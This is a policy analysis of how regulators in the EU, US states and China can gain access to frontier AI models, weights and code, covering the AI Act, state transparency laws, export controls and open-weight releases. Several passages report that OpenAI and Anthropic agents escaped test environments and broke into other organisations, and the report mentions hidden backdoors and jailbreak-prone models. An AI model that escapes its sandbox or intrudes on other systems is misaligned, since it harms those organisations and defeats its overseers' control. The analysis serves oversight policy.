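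Commission officials went to San Francisco in late May, and on 1 June the Commission confirmed that Anthropic had offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The terms were still open, and according to Clubic's *Claude Mythos arrive à l'ENISA, mais l'Europe veut garder ses données*, one unresolved question was how much Anthropic would see of European systems. An agency that uses a model to search its software for flaws has to give the model access to that software, and the company running the model might see it too.

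Eleven days later the American export-control order barred all foreigners from Mythos 5. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the order had cut off ENISA, while Cisco and some other early testers kept access to the preview version. However, ENISA may not have had working access before the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of argument over the type and scope of access, which the order complicated.

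Clubic also reported that Anthropic required American approval before giving any foreign government access. That is plausible, but no stronger source seems to confirm that Anthropic required this before the June order.

On 10 September, more than three months after the offer, the Commission announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1. It had already received OpenAI's most advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun releasing a week earlier (Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos, le modèle d'IA le plus puissant* (2026)).

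ENISA's access can help Europe prepare for attacks that use such models. But it isn't a regulator's inspection, and ENISA can't fine Anthropic under the AI Act for withholding something. There is no public sign that ENISA received weights, source code or a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests.

### What has the AI Office done since August?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins at other organisations before telling the public. On 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, one of its officials left open whether it would "follow up more formally", according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

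The AI Office issued its first formal information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq. One set asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* instead reports that Regnier gave "more than 30" as the total number of companies across both sets. He wouldn't say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a request.

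Accounts of the requests to those two companies don't fully agree. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's questions about the break-ins to October. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) says the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November. The October questions may have followed earlier ones from August, but no official chronology is available. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments.

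If the questions went out in October, the replies took between three and eight weeks. That is quick for a regulator, but the models Epoch AI ranks first have typically held that position for only about seven weeks. By the time the AI Office has read the replies and decided whether to demand access, the developer may have a newer model.

In December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of that month, there is no public record of an Article 92 access decision against any developer, or of a fine under Article 101. The Commission might keep an access decision confidential, but the spokesperson's answer suggests that neither company had received one.

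The Commission can demand access before it opens proceedings, so the planned cases needn't delay an evaluation. An evaluation would also be useful because, although written replies can describe how an agent got out of its test environment, inspectors would need the model and the test software to check whether it could get out again.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Some legal experts say the Act applies only to models on the market and so doesn't cover the tests in which the agents escaped. A Commission official answered that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*).

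The companies have a reasonable argument from the text. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Developers normally put a model on the market by supplying it to customers, and an agent that breaks out of a test hasn't been supplied to anyone. The same article excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, which might help the Commission. But a test meant to stay isolated isn't an obvious example of that.

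The Commission's better argument probably rests on Article 55, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. If a developer already sells such a model in Europe, the Commission could treat careless testing of that model as a failure of risk assessment. This argument is harder to apply to a separate model that has never left the company.

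The answer also determines which weights the Commission can demand. If Article 92 doesn't cover unreleased models, the AI Office can inspect a company's released model but not the more capable one behind it, a gap similar to the one in the American framework. A model offered only to American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was in September, may not be on the EU market either, so when the US government restricts a model to American users, it may also put it beyond the AI Office's reach.

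### What can the Commission do if a developer refuses?

The Commission can fine the developer, but Article 92 doesn't let officials enter a building or seize a server. If the weights are in an American data centre, the Commission needs the developer to give it access.

Fining a developer takes time, because the Commission first has to open proceedings, send preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply and let the developer see the case file. The developer can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts. The Commission must impose the fine within five years of the end of the refusal, though some of its actions restart that period, normally up to a total of ten years.

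Daily penalties would put more pressure than a single fine on a developer that kept refusing. Uuk pointed out that both the Act and the draft refer to periodic penalty payments without explaining when the Commission may impose them or how large they can be. The final regulation doesn't explain this either. A rich developer might therefore prefer one fine to an inspection, although the Commission could make a new request and fine it again.

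Losing the European market would be a greater threat. Article 5 of the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. To do this, the Commission needs initial evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety. A refusal to give access could be evidence of an infringement, but it doesn't by itself show that the model is dangerous. CCIA Europe argued that the Act grants such emergency powers only over AI systems, meaning finished products, and not the models inside them. If a court agreed, the Commission would have to use Article 93 of the Act, which lets it request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

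A developer that thinks a request goes too far has few options before the deadline. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, complained that the draft gave companies no way to contest the terms of access before complying, according to PPC Land. The final regulation doesn't provide one either. A developer could ask a European court to suspend the decision. Suspension would matter most if the Commission wanted a copy of the weights, because winning the case later wouldn't undo a leak.

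### What if American law forbids access?

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation has an exception for a developer whose own government forbids it to comply. The regulation's ban on "other constraints" could cover legal ones. But the Commission doesn't have to impose a fine, and the Act requires any fine to be proportionate. The Commission would struggle to justify a large fine on a company that had been refused an American export licence.

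An informal request from the White House is a much weaker excuse, because a company can legally ignore it. If OpenAI refused the AI Office because of a request like the one about British testers in September, the Commission could reasonably treat the refusal as the company's own choice.

The Commission can also design its request to avoid some of the conflict. It may extend a deadline if the developer gives good reasons, which would leave time for a licence application. It could ask to query a model on American servers, which is less likely to count as an export than a transfer of weights. Because the implementing regulation sets no nationality requirement for appointed experts, the Commission could also avoid a deemed export by sending an American expert to the developer's office.

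If the US government blocked every form of access, the Commission could still try to restrict the model in Europe. European customers would lose the product, and the EU would need more than the lack of an inspection to justify the restriction.

The threat of American retaliation may affect whether the Commission uses its legal powers. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could raise tensions further. If, for example, a fine of €1.2 billion led the United States to add five percentage points to its tariff on €100 billion of European exports, the extra duties would come to €5 billion a year. Much of that cost would fall on companies unconnected to AI. Washington could also retaliate by restricting European agencies' access to the models they use for cyber defence.

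It is too early to tell whether such threats have held the AI Office back. Even without them, a cautious regulator would start with information requests in the first four months of a new law. Despite the tension, the Commission has opened formal cases against American companies under other laws, including a January 2026 investigation of X over its Grok chatbot. A decision demanding a leading developer's weights would be a harder test, because American officials also regard the weights as a security asset.

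## Do transparency rules adopted by one jurisdiction alone work?

Transparency rules adopted by one jurisdiction can work if they apply to every company that sells there and keep sensitive material away from competitors. The laws that American states had passed by September 2026 roughly meet both conditions, but their requirements are limited. They require developers to publish documents and report serious incidents, but none expressly gives officials a right to examine weights or source code.

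### What do the state laws require?

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, set the pattern. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks, including how they protect unreleased weights, and a report on each new model by its release. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models they use internally. The office may therefore learn about unreleased models that the federal review misses.

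New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and reports as California's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

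An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly outside audit and let state officials see unredacted safety protocols, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Neither requirement is in the transparency and reporting sections of the final act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the new office can make rules, so the details may still change.

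Illinois revived the audit requirement in SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, says it is the first state AI law to require an audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it is following its own framework and the law's other transparency rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer can require the auditor to work on site and can restrict copying and note-taking.

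The Illinois act doesn't mention weights or source code among these materials, but an auditor might sometimes need them. For example, if a developer promises in its framework that a classifier screens every request, the auditor could reasonably ask for the configuration files and logs, and perhaps some of the code. Asking for the weights would be harder to justify, because the audit checks whether the developer kept its promises and doesn't test the model itself.

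California added two laws about auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating expert "independent verification organizations". Developers don't have to hire one, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), but if someone sues over harm, a court may treat an audit that meets the identified standards as relevant evidence. An earlier version would have created a separate state commission with its own safety standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and then bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits the law covers (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)).

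| Law | What it reaches | Who sees the material |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Documents, and incident reports within 15 days | The public sees the documents; the Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and internal-use summaries |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Documents, and incident reports within 72 hours | The public sees the documents; the Department of Financial Services gets the rest |
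| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from January 2027) | Documents, incident reports within 72 hours, and a yearly audit from 2028 | The auditor sees unredacted material; officials and the public get a redacted audit report |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary assessments | The state sees the verifiers' methods, with redactions |
| California AB 1405 | The conduct of auditors | The audited company receives the audit report |

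In California, New York and Illinois, a developer may redact its public disclosures to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. The developer decides what to redact, and none of the three laws sets out a procedure for an official to inspect the original and decide whether the redaction was justified.

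The incident rules also have a gap, because all three states require developers to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or catastrophic harm. If a rival country's hackers copied a frontier model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to tell any of these states.

### Does the jurisdiction that acts alone fall behind?

Critics of unilateral transparency rules argue that disclosure takes up a developer's time and exposes its secrets. Because rivals elsewhere don't have to disclose, these critics say, the jurisdiction that adopts the rule becomes less competitive.

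The cost depends mostly on what the developer has to reveal and to whom. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law mainly prevents quietly abandoning the practice. Publishing a report on the day of release needn't delay the release. Even if an audit cost $5 million a year, which is only a guess, that would be 1% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold and 0.025% for one with revenue of $20 billion.

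Delay would matter more if an overseer had to inspect each model before release. If inspections held back every release by 30 days, a developer four months ahead of its competitors would lose about a quarter of its commercial lead. Its research could continue during the inspections, so the country's technical lead would shrink much less.

The risk of exposing secrets is a stronger reason for caution when a law makes developers publish information such as their training methods, because rivals in every country could read it. Rivals would learn nothing from a confidential report to a state office unless it leaked.

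Whether a law burdens local companies more than their rivals depends on which companies it covers. Suppose California required inspections only of companies headquartered there. A competitor in Texas or Beijing could sell the same product to Californians without being inspected, and a Californian company could avoid inspections by moving. If the law instead covered every company that sold in California, the competitor would be inspected too, and the Californian company could not avoid inspections by moving.

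New York and Illinois chose the broader approach of covering models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state. Their laws can therefore reach a Chinese developer with customers in Chicago, although the size thresholds probably exclude many foreign rivals. Moonshot's Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and used 32 billion of its parameters for each one. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token puts its training at about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold. Later Chinese models may be much closer to the threshold, but for now the laws mainly burden large American companies.

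The disadvantage is therefore small under the present state laws. The argument would be much stronger against a law that required one country's developers to publish their code or give copies of their weights to a poorly protected office.

### Can a large market set the rules for everyone?

The opposite argument is that one jurisdiction can change practice worldwide if its market is big enough. Anu Bradford, a law professor, named this the Brussels effect after the European Union's influence on products sold far outside Europe. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, applies the idea to AI. It distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the rules.

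A de facto effect requires a market too valuable for companies to leave and a regulator able to write and enforce strict rules. Customers must be unable to avoid the rules easily by moving, and making a separate version for the regulated market must cost more than applying its rules everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the EU's AI rules to have both effects. They thought the de facto effect particularly likely for large American technology companies selling systems that the draft AI Act classed as high-risk.

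Their analysis came before the EU finished its rules for general-purpose models, but it is easy to extend. If a law requires changes to the weights, such as removing a hidden backdoor, a developer will probably make them for everyone, since training and maintaining two frontier models is expensive. If a law requires only a filter on answers, the developer can switch it on in just that country.

When a company publishes a safety framework to comply with California's rules, people in Japan can read it too. But one government's right to inspect a model doesn't extend to others. A developer that lets the EU's AI Office examine its weights can still refuse the Japanese government, which will benefit only if the AI Office publishes or shares its findings.

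The de jure effect is clearer among the American states. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to use the same core template, after California and New York. Copying can also weaken rules. New York dropped its audit requirement as it moved closer to California's law, but Illinois then went further than either.

### When would a developer delay, offer less or leave?

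A developer will normally stay in a market if its profit there exceeds the cost of complying. Suppose inspections cost it $20 million a year and add a 1% chance of a leak that would cost $3.3 billion, the earlier estimate for losing a four-month lead. The expected cost is $53 million, so a developer that earns $500 million a year in the market should stay.

If the regulator instead demanded a copy of the weights and had a 20% chance of losing it, the expected cost would rise to $680 million and the developer should leave. If the developer could offer an older model whose leak would cost only $500 million, the expected cost would fall to $120 million, and staying would be worthwhile if customers would still pay enough for that model. Delay can make sense for the same reason, since the model is older by the time the regulator receives it.

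Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe several times:

- Google opened its Bard chatbot to American users in March 2023 but not to the EU until July. Ireland's data protection regulator had said that Google hadn't given it enough information about privacy.
- In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features because the EU's competition rules might force it to weaken users' privacy and security. They reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.
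- In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its next models that handle images from the EU, and blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. It still offered a text-only model there.

All three companies gave reasons that suited them, and an outsider can't tell how much of a delay was caused by the law and how much by an unfinished product. The disputes were about privacy and competition law, and none involved a demand for model weights. They show that companies will postpone a product or offer less of it when they consider the rules costly or unclear.

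Threats to leave altogether are less reliable. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

California, New York and Illinois together produce about a quarter of American economic output, so a developer would need a very good reason to leave all three. No leading developer appears to have withdrawn a model from California because of SB 53. This is only weak evidence about stricter laws, because publishing a framework is much less burdensome for a developer than having its weights inspected.

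### Washington's attempt to override the states

The federal government has tried to stop states from making such rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered onerous. Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review.

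An executive order can't repeal a state law. The administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that, and in March 2026 the White House published a proposal for Congress to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome. Congress had apparently not passed it by the autumn, when California adopted its two auditing laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so a suitably worded act of Congress could end most of these duties at once.

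SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If a contract for testing or classified work required the developer to keep a model's risks secret, the developer might not have to disclose them to California.

A court challenge would be less certain to succeed. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. A state can therefore set conditions for selling in its market even when most of the cost falls elsewhere. Developers might still argue that state transparency laws conflict with federal law or force them to speak, arguments the Court didn't address in the pork case.

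The administration's main argument is competition with China. According to the December order, American companies are in a race with adversaries, and 50 different sets of state rules would slow them down, especially start-ups. State officials reply that nobody else is acting. California state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's safety risks, according to his office. Governor Gavin Newsom wanted "sustained action from every level of government" (MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026)).

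The concern about start-ups has little bearing on these laws, since the framework and audit duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The states also haven't produced very different rules so far. A published safety framework also seems unlikely to help a Chinese laboratory catch up, especially when the developer can redact its secrets.

Multiple sets of rules would be a more serious concern if other states copied Illinois and each required a separate auditor, since every extra auditor adds to the risk of a leak. Illinois will accept compliance with an equally strict federal rule in place of its own but has no similar provision for other states' laws. One auditor could still prepare reports for several states, and a single federal audit would be even safer. This is a reason for Congress to replace the state duties with a national one, but not to remove them without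 a replacement.

### Why would developers support a rule that binds them all?

A developer can reasonably refuse to disclose something alone and still want a law that makes every developer disclose it. In an industry with two developers, for example, disclosure might cost the developer that discloses $10 million but make customers trust the whole industry more, which would be worth $8 million to each developer.

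| | The other developer discloses | The other developer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| This developer discloses | Gains $6 million | Loses $2 million |
| This developer stays silent | Gains $8 million | Gains nothing |

Each company is $2 million better off staying silent, whatever the other does. If both stay silent, neither gains anything, but if both disclosed, each would gain $6 million. A law that requires both companies to disclose gives each of them that $6 million gain.

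Anthropic made much the same argument when it endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It warned that without a legal duty, developers of increasingly powerful models would have more reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes in order to compete. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on one. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. That would have spared companies some duplication and let them meet California's requirements through commitments they had already made.

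By 2026 the dispute had moved from publishing documents to paying outsiders to check them. Audits were the contentious part of the Illinois bill for some industry groups, according to Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*. California avoided that fight by making SB 813's assessments voluntary. But a voluntary scheme doesn't solve the problem in the table, because a developer that hires a verifier still has a cost its competitors can avoid.

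The six companies whose executives signed the White House accord in September 2026 had already promised to hire independent auditors, so they had less reason to object to a compulsory audit. A law like Illinois' adds penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and it imposes the same duty on competitors that did not sign the accord.

A developer's support for a common rule depends on what the rule requires. Companies can agree fairly easily to publish frameworks that most of them already have. Shared access to weights would be harder to agree on, because a leak would hurt the leading developer most and might help the others. The leader would probably also want the rule to bind its foreign competitors, which no American state can guarantee.

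## How do China's rules and open-weight models change the choice?

Chinese regulators can test an AI service before its public launch and make the provider explain how it works, but no public rule seems to explicitly require providers to hand over weights or source code. Several leading Chinese developers publish their weights anyway, so regulators in any country can examine them, though usually only after release. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that could make it easier for a developer to publish a large model's weights than to send them privately to a foreign regulator.

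### What can Chinese regulators ask for?

China's main rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, have been in force since August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in China. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and the provider's own assessment of it.

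TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024, requires testers to draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more. At least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were also testing companies' models themselves with batches of questions, many about politics, and reviewing training data. Such tests can catch forbidden content, but they would probably miss a hidden backdoor.

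Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, inspectors can make a provider explain the sources, size and types of its training data and how its algorithm works. The provider must also give "necessary" technical and data support, and the inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential. Officials could argue that necessary support includes access to weights or code. Other Chinese laws require companies to give technical help to the police and state security agencies, and to cooperate with intelligence work. Outsiders do not seem to know whether officials have used any of these powers to obtain a model's weights.

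The Interim Measures don't apply to a model that a company develops but doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so they leave much the same gap for internal models as the American framework does.

### Could China stop a developer from sharing abroad?

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, when President Trump was threatening to shut TikTok out of the United States unless it sold its American business (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, banning the export of six and requiring a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

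The licence requirement would cover a large model's weights, important checkpoints, source code and architecture. A model would qualify if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, if it had at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranked in the global top ten. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that computing. Four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. It is much harder to predict which models would meet the ranking test, because the draft names no ranking body and a high place on a single measure, such as training efficiency, might be enough.

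The draft was still not final on 1 December, according to Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026). But companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since 16 October. Registration hasn't stopped all sharing. Chinese state media said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing (IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*).

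Public accounts of the draft don't mention foreign regulators, but its treatment of customers suggests how it would apply to them.

| What a foreign regulator wants from a Chinese developer | Likely position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights the developer has already published | No licence needed |
| Queries to a model running in China | No licence needed |
| A copy of unpublished weights above a threshold | An export that needs a licence, even if the developer keeps the intellectual property |
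| Inspection of those weights at the developer's office in China | Unclear, since nothing crosses the border until the inspector goes home with findings |

The Commerce Ministry told reporters that a developer that wants to publish a restricted model would get an automatic licence almost immediately. It also promised automatic licences for joint research that uses foreign resources and for work on international standards, but it did not mention disclosure to a foreign regulator. A developer might therefore wait longer for permission to show weights to a regulator in Brussels than for permission to publish them. The ministry may still fix this, since it hasn't released all the details of its easier procedures, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

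An older law, China's Data Security Law of 2021, could be a bigger obstacle. It forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Weights are data under the law's broad definition, and the EU's AI Office might count as a law enforcement body because it enforces the AI Act. If so, a Chinese developer would need Beijing's approval before handing over even a small unpublished model. Like an American developer under an export ban, it could be fined in Europe for refusing or punished at home for complying.

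### What does publishing the weights reveal?

Anyone with enough hardware can test an open-weight model, train it further to bring out hidden abilities, and read its activations. They don't need the developer's permission, and the developer can't watch the tests or edit the report. CAISI, the US testing centre, has used this freedom to test Chinese models. In May 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best models, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

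Independent testers have found that Chinese open-weight models are much easier to jailbreak than American ones, and that several write less secure code for some users than for others (Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*). A developer might not have volunteered the second finding. Because Kimi K3's weights are public, a small foreign institute has better access to it than most evaluators get to a closed American model.

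Open-weight releases leave out the training data, the programs that prepare it and the training code, as ChinaTalk notes. So an overseer might discover that a model favours one government's position but be unable to tell whether the developer intended it. The published files also don't show which version runs on the company's own service, or what its unreleased models can do.

Outside review of open weights can also come too late. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July, so outsiders could examine the weights only after the model was in use. If they then found that the model could help someone build a weapon, Moonshot could change its own service but not the copies people had downloaded.

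Unlike publishing weights, confidential disclosure lets a developer show one regulator its training code, data records and an unreleased model without showing anyone else. The regulator can ask for changes before release, but the public has to trust its conclusions. An open-weight developer could do both by publishing its weights and giving a regulator the unpublished code and data records in confidence. Once the weights are public, refusing a regulator access to them protects little.

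Overseers also can't count on Chinese companies continuing to publish model weights. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the export proposal similarly, saying in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off open models now but is making clear that it can.

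### Why did the United States exempt open-weight models?

On 4 August 2026 White House officials told American AI companies that the new review framework would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. American open-weight models are reportedly exempt too (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

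The administration hasn't published its reasons. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said at a security conference that it wanted to support American open-source AI, which he said had a "tremendous role". He also warned that a regulatory regime would harm the industry and be obsolete within 48 hours. That is an argument for a light framework in general and doesn't explain why only closed models should be reviewed.

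The exemption probably makes little difference for Chinese models. The framework is voluntary, and a Chinese company would have little reason to give the NSA a model before release. American testers can download the weights afterwards.

The exemption is harder to justify for American developers. An open-weight developer can't recall its model, so testing before release is more valuable than for a closed one. The exemption also lets a company avoid review by publishing the weights of a model it might otherwise have kept closed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government reviews of both kinds. His company sells closed models and would benefit if its open competitors faced the same delays, but the argument about recall doesn't depend on his motives.

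Some officials considered restricting open-weight models. Industry leaders objected that such models help AI develop and make it more secure. They included Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that people use to run these models. No later change to the exemption appears to have become public, but outsiders could easily miss one because the framework is secret.

### Does strict review help Chinese rivals?

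Critics of strict oversight say it delays closed American models and sends customers to Chinese open-weight ones. So far, the delays have been short compared with closed models' lead over open ones. Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about four months from January to May 2026, before the June executive order set up the review and before the export ban on Anthropic's models. The 12-day delay to GPT-5.6 was about a tenth of that lead. In October, Epoch estimated that open models lagged by six to seven months in cyber skills, the main focus of the American review.

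A delayed release may also slow rivals. A company that trains on a closed model's answers can't start until it has access to the model, so a 12-day review doesn't necessarily let it catch up by 12 days.

Chinese models were popular before any of this. Downloads of DeepSeek's models grew nearly 1,000% after January 2025, according to a US government evaluation. By mid-2026, Chinese models processed about 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Its users may care more about price than most customers do, so this share may not reflect the whole market. The Manhattan Institute gives two explanations for their success that have little to do with safety reviews. It credits largely their price, and adds that American companies release open models too irregularly for developers to plan around them.

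Sudden bans, however, give buyers abroad a good reason to want a model that nobody can switch off. At the G7 summit in June, French President Emmanuel Macron warned that American AI companies would suffer if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight. Two days after the ban on Anthropic's models, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen (Lawfare), though the city must have started work on it before the ban.

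The claim is therefore weak for a short review with a known deadline, and more convincing for bans that arrive without warning. China's export proposal may also make buyers nervous, although it can't take away copies they already have.

### Can a government control published weights?

A government can do little about existing copies of open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if they apply at the right chokepoints. Computing power is one such chokepoint. In November the United States restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). Such limits can delay new models but don't affect those already released. Just Security accepts that export controls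 may delay AI development, but argues that they can't determine who leads in AI when open weights spread worldwide.

The January 2025 American rule on weights covered only closed models, because the Commerce Department judged that the benefits of letting developers publish weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* pointed out that this gave developers an incentive to publish, since publication freed a model from the controls. The Chinese draft creates a similar incentive, because a company that publishes a large model before the rules take effect avoids them.

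If the United States required a licence to publish weights, it might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The case law is less clear than *The Open Weight Paradox* suggests when it says that courts have consistently treated code as protected speech and that a ban on publishing it must pass the strictest legal test. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

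Weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody can read them as instructions. But researchers do study published weights and build on one another's findings. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it an open question whether weights are protected speech, and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. One model is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court required film censors to decide quickly, submit to prompt court review, and prove that the film was unprotected. A secret review with no appeal would not meet those requirements.

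A duty to show weights to an inspector in confidence should be easier to defend if the developer stays free to publish them. A Chinese company operating in China has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to download its model could claim a right to receive it.

### What has the US–China dialogue produced?

The United States and China agreed to start a dialogue on AI after Xi's visit to the White House in September (The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls* (2026)). Axios reported that they had also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. No public account says either country has promised to show the other its weights, source code or safety test results.

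When China proposed its export controls three weeks later, its Commerce Ministry said it supported talks on the spread of AI technology and loss of control. Governments could discuss those risks, or warn each other about an escaped agent, without exchanging any part of a model. Mutual access to weights would be much harder to agree on, since each government now treats its best models as technology to keep from the other.

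## Can an overseer inspect a model without holding a copy?

An overseer can inspect a model without holding a copy, and in 2026 outside researchers began doing so inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. These researchers depend heavily on the developers, who own the machines, supply the data and decide what stays hidden. Cryptography could reduce that dependence, but the most advanced public trial so far used a small model that runs on one chip.

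An overseer can combine several methods.

| Method | What the overseer learns | What the developer reveals | What the overseer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised work on site | Answers that need weights, code, logs or staff | Whatever inspectors see and remember | That the model is the right one and the records are complete |
| Research interface | Activations, and behaviour after further training | Measurements, and usually some of the architecture | That the server ran the request on the right model |
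| Secure enclave | Results of tests the developer can't read | Agreed results, and code for review | The chip's maker, the machine's host and the software |
| Commitment (hash) | Whether two sets of weights are identical | A short number | Whoever computes the number on the live servers |
| Zero-knowledge proof | That particular weights produced a particular answer | The answer, and usually the architecture | The mathematics and the proof software |

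### Working on site, and the chemical weapons precedent

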